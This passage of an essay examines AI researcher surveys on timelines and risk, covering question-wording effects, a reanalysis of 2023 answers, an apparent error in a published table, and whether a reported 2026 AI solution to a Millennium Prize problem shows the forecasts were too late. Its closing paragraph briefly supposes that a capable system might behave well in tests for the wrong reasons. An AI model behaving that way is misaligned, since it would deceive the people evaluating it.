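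The effect was even larger in some of the 2016 answers. When asked for the probability within 20 years, the median respondent gave 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for all occupations, a thousandfold difference.

The answers also depend on whether the question asks for dates or probabilities. In 2023, half of the respondents gave years for set probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for set years. The combined answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years for the first group and within 34 years for the second. Mowshowitz calls the survey "full of contradictions", which is fair as a description of the results, but individual respondents may have been consistent, since each saw only one version of these questions.

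*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers, treating the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question. Giving them equal weight and taking the median across respondents instead of the average produced a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski recommends a single combined result because readers otherwise pick the one they like. He checked 20 works that cite the survey and found that seven reported a date for tasks or occupations. Six of these gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both.

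Quoting 2047 alone is misleading, but I would be wary of replacing it with 2073, since that date comes from mixing two sets of quite different answers.

More usefully, he shows how the answers are distributed. The middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. For occupations, the answers for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, near 0% and near 100%, so an average near 50% in those years comes largely from people who are confident in opposite directions. The answers for tasks don't split this way in any year.

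These experiments all concern dates, and AI Impacts has done much less to test the wording of the premise questions. Adding an example to the definition of safety research made no difference, while mentioning loss of control seems to have raised estimates of disaster. Russell's argument has had the same wording in every published round, so nobody knows how much the 54% would change if respondents read a different statement of the problem. Fairly small changes would matter for the overlap, because nobody would have to hold both views if the 54% and the 53% were each ten points lower, and at least 27% would have to hold both if they were each ten points higher.

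Karger and colleagues found the largest wording effect, a factor of nearly a million, among college graduates. A reduction that large would turn 5% into one in 20 million. The people who gave the low estimates had both seen examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X", so the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible. Grace points out that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that the lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. Someone who has just read about lightning deaths may pick a number of a similar size.

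AI Impacts could give the same examples to a random group of AI researchers to find out whether they are just as easy to influence. Until it does, the extinction medians are the ESPAI results most open to doubt for this reason. The explosion question is less sensitive at the low end, because 10% and one in a million both fall in its lowest band, and the importance question doesn't involve probabilities.

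### Does more thought go with more concern?

If researchers became more worried the more they thought about AI, that might be a reason to take the worried ones more seriously. Grace and colleagues published two contradictory sets of figures on this, both about the long-run outcomes of HLMI.

| | Little or very little thought | A lot or a great deal of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Gave "extremely good" outcomes more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
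| Gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for "extremely good" | 10% | 15% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |

If 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of more than 10%, their median must be above 10%, but the last row lists it as 5%. The figures for extremely good outcomes conflict too. The January 2024 preprint contains the same numbers, so the error predates the journal version.

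The survey's overall results show that the percentages in the table are wrong. The table implies that 34% of the 621 people who had thought little about the subject and 71% of the 1,113 who had thought a lot about it gave extremely bad outcomes more than 10%, which is about 1,000 people. But only 38% of all 2,704 respondents, or about 1,030 people, gave them *at least* 10%. That leaves about 30 such people among the remaining 970, most of whom had presumably given the subject a moderate amount of thought. It isn't believable that only 3% of this middle group would answer this way when the shares in the other two groups were so much higher.

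The figures would be consistent if someone swapped the 41% and the 71% by mistake and wrote "more than 10%" instead of "at least 10%". In that case, 41% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The remaining respondents would come out at about 37%, between the two groups, and all four medians would fit as well. This is only an inference, but anyone with the released data could quickly check it.

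The medians are therefore the safer figures, as are the separate medians for extinction or similar disempowerment (9% for those who had thought a lot, 5% for those who had thought little). They suggest that researchers who had thought more were slightly more concerned. These researchers also seem to have been more hopeful, since their median for extremely good outcomes was 15%, compared with 10% among those who had thought less. Even if the link between thought and concern is real, some researchers may have thought more because they were already worried.

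### Testing one forecast

Researchers' opinions about the future would deserve more weight if their earlier forecasts had turned out well. One of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey was to solve a longstanding mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. Respondents collectively gave this a 50% chance of being feasible by about 2050, the latest date for any of the tasks.

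Less than three years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, the agents may have had human help that the survey question excludes. That would make the case less clear-cut, but a forecast of 2050 would still look much too late.

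A forecast of a 50% chance by 2050 still leaves some chance of an early success. For comparison, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance within 24 years and a 10% chance within about four. If their forecasts for the mathematical problem were spread over time in a similar way, they gave less than a 10% chance to what happened. Even good forecasters should sometimes be surprised like this, and anyone who picks one task out of 39 after the event can easily find a bad miss. A fair test would score all 39 forecasts. Researchers have also not always underestimated progress. For 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, later respondents gave later dates.

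Even so, respondents expected this task to take longest, and their forecast was far too late. This is some evidence that the 2023 dates for HLMI were also too late, which matters for other premises where answers depend partly on timing. A researcher who thought power-seeking unlikely by 2043 only because capable systems would come later should now think it more likely. One who accepted Russell's argument but thought the work could wait should now see more value in starting it.

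The forecasting error bears less directly on the answers about whether Russell's problem is real, important or hard, because those answers aren't forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and no event on a particular date will show who was right. Someone who is bad at predicting when machines will prove theorems can still be good at noticing that an objective leaves out something people care about. Grace similarly defends the survey by arguing that even unreliable guesses disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

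Researchers who overestimated the difficulty of mathematics may not have overestimated the difficulty of alignment, because solutions to alignment are harder to check. A computer can check a proof, so AI agents can try a huge number of approaches and find out which ones work. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a system's objective matches what people value, and a capable system might behave well in tests for the wrong reasons.
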